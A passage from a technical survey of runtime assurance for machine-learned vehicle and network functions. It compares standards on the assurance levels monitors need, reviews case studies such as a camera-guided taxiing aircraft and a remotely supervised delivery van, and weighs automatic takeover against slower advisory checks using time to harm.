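For example, suppose a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 14 m/s, its hovering function in up to 10 m/s and its landing function in up to 12 m/s. The coverage ends at 12 m/s, even if the designer wanted the drone to fly in winds of 15 m/s. Taken literally, the formula would also allow a monitor for one hazard to be paired with a recovery function for another. *ASTM F3269*, an article by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, closes this gap by requiring that the monitor can trigger a suitable recovery function.

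The sources give different requirements for the monitor's assurance level. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Neogi and colleagues require the monitor to have a higher level than the system it watches. They also require an available mitigating action, assured to the level that the function needs, and a guarantee that the monitor and the action together keep the system safe or return it to safety. Brat and Pai require a level that matches the risk from the worst effects the monitor should mitigate and is no lower than the monitored system's.

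These requirements are compatible if the level a function needs differs from the level it has reached. For example, a neural network might need level A but have reached no level, in which case a level A monitor satisfies all three requirements.

By the same reasoning, an advisory service that supports a level A claim must itself meet level A. This would be difficult for a tool like the one in *ACCESS*, which runs engineers' scripts on a large model. A more practical design might move the few checks that support the claim into small monitors, like those Copilot generates, and leave the rest of the assurance case to a less rigorously verified service.

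Even a small monitor can be wrong, so engineers have to verify its specification as well as its code. Torens and colleagues published a monitor that checks the positions other aircraft broadcast. One requirement is that the bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees when the other aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away. But the published code treats this requirement as met when the error is greater than 0.8 degrees, and sounds the alarm otherwise. As printed, the rule would accept bad data and reject good data.

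Brat and Pai insist that a monitored function must still be assured, whereas the ASTM standard allows functions that have not gone through conventional assurance. They also define runtime assurance more broadly than the standard does, including monitors that only trigger a warning. One of their examples is the method GPS receivers use to compare redundant satellite measurements and warn of faulty signals. NASA's scheme therefore includes advice, although most of its recommendations about responses assume a fallback function.

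European and American guidance on machine learning in aircraft was still developing in 2025 and 2026. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), it is expected to become an accepted way to comply with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules. *GURU* (2026) still described the standard as in development in November 2026. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) cites recent documents from the agency, including a 2025 notice of proposed amendment on trustworthy AI and a 2026 proposal for a third issue of its AI guidance.

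A monitor alone is unlikely to be enough for certification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Runtime monitoring, formal verification and architectural limits each met only some of the certification objectives.

### Combining a fast guard with a slower service

Advice and takeover can work in the same vehicle. A fast takeover mechanism guards the control loop, while a slower advisory service checks whether the design's assumptions still hold, whether the surroundings are suitable and whether the mission should continue. The takeover mechanism protects the vehicle if the decision logic ignores the advice, and the service can detect problems that take too long to assess within a control cycle.

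Belter and Głąbowski (2026) note in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that some mobile network controllers work on timescales between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. A check inside one of their control loops must finish before the loop's deadline, so Belter and Głąbowski distinguish checks that delay a decision from checks that run alongside it. A 0.8-second evaluation, as in the stopping example, would take most or all of the available time.

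Conditions can change after the slower checks finish. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, one controller decides to switch off a radio carrier because traffic is low. The decision passes its check, but another controller then predicts a surge in demand. Their proposed assurance layer, which they have not tested, would attach the underlying assumptions to each decision and check them again before the decision takes effect. Here it would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The layer could also delay, reject or reverse decisions, which goes well beyond advice.

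### SYSAI and R2U2

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, combines the R2U2 monitor with SYSAI, a statistical tool that explores a system's behaviour before deployment. The case study is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi. SYSAI runs the aircraft in a simulator, builds a model of the results and concentrates further runs near the boundary between success and failure. The aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline at a satisfactory rate only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because the network had not learned to handle darker images and the aircraft's own shadow.

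SYSAI also showed that a spot of dirt on the camera lens could make the system fail if it appeared near the horizon or the front wheel, but had little effect in many other parts of the image. The monitor therefore compares the dirt's position with a map of the risky regions and ignores brief obstructions, which should cause fewer false alarms than reacting to every spot.

The paper's introduction calls for proposing mitigations to the decision-making layers, but its architecture sends R2U2's verdict to a switch that replaces the neural network with a fallback. The fallback might estimate the aircraft's position from its previous movement, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. The paper reports results from the simulator analysis but no detection rates for the monitor and no test of the switch.

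A layered version could use the same analysis for both takeover and advice. The switch would respond to dirt in a critical region, while the decision logic could use the results on lighting to avoid taxiing in the late afternoon. R2U2 typically runs once or ten times per second. At the case study's speed limit of 5 m/s, the aircraft could travel up to 5 metres between checks at the slower rate, or half a metre at the faster one. The faster rate would therefore be more useful for the switch than for advice about the time of day.

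### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between a delivery van's computer and a remote safety driver. The computer uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone around it. It triggers an emergency stop if a laser scanner detects an obstacle in the zone or a camera image is too blurred. Only a safety driver can release the brake.

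The team's delivery scenario includes three emergency stops, each of which needs a different solution:

- The road narrows. The remote driver selects a slower mode with a smaller safe zone, and the van passes through.
- Children run into the road after a ball. The driver waits until they have left.
- Leaves cover the front camera. The driver asks the postman to remove them.

The van's computer can stop the van safely without interpreting these situations. The remote driver, who must understand them, has time to do so because the van is stationary.

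The remote driver can command the van, so this slower layer has more authority than an advisory service. It can also relax the fast layer's limits by choosing the smaller safe zone. That is reasonable if the van slows down first, since halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. In other designs, too, the slower layer should be able to relax a limit only under conditions that engineers have verified as part of the fast layer. Otherwise, a mistaken judgement about the surroundings could remove the protection against collisions.

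Aniculaesei and colleagues tested parts of the design on a track with a full-size vehicle. The vehicle drove towards stationary obstacles at about 5 to 20 km/h and stopped at least a metre before them. It also completed several laps without unnecessary stops. Because the team had adjusted the safe zone and the sensor filters to get these results, the tests show that the design can work but not how often it would fail elsewhere. The team left moving obstacles to future work and did not implement a planned monitor that would judge whether the current situation resembled those tested before deployment. That monitor is the part of the design closest to the service in *ACCESS*.

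### Choosing between advice and takeover

Time to harm is the easiest criterion to apply. Advice can prevent a hazard only if:

time to harm > time to verdict + time to decide + time to respond

Each term on the right should be the longest time that can occur. If the condition fails, the vehicle needs a faster mechanism that takes control.

A takeover also needs a fallback that works in the current situation. Where no complete fallback exists, limiting the untrusted function may be enough. Torens and colleagues propose this for a system that warns a pilot about other aircraft. If the monitor cannot validate part of the data, the system may offer only horizontal manoeuvres, or withhold a warning. This works only if the reduced output is still useful and the pilot can manage without the rest. The pilot can be the fallback too. In one of Nagarajan and colleagues' examples, the pilot can disengage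 a machine-learned autopilot if the automatic protection fails.

The consequences of a false intervention affect how cautious the takeover can be. A needless stop does little harm to a slow delivery van's work, as long as stopping does not create a new danger. In another of Nagarajan and colleagues' examples, a cargo drone's takeover mechanism terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. The operator could lose the drone to a false alarm, but failing to terminate the flight when necessary could endanger people on the ground. Advice can give the operator an earlier chance to turn the drone back, with termination as a last resort.

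If engineers can verify that the decision logic responds to advice in time, advice may be enough even for a safety-critical claim. Otherwise, they can add a small rule that the planner cannot bypass, or use the advice without relying on it in the safety case.

The following examples apply these criteria:

| Situation | Time to harm | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle appears in front of a van | Seconds or less | Automatic braking |
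| Dirt covers a critical part of a taxiing aircraft's camera image | Seconds | Switch to a fallback, and send the diagnosis to the decision logic |
| The light will soon be unsuitable for a camera | Minutes or hours | Advice to finish early or delay departure |
| A sensor fails more often than the assurance case assumed | Days or weeks, if a backup covers each failure | Advice to repair it or shorten missions |

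Some hazards develop too quickly for advice and have no verified fallback. The drone in the earlier example faces such a hazard if its planner fails in a 13 m/s wind, because the monitor works at that wind speed but neither recovery function does. Until engineers develop a recovery function for stronger winds, the drone should not fly in them under that planner's control.
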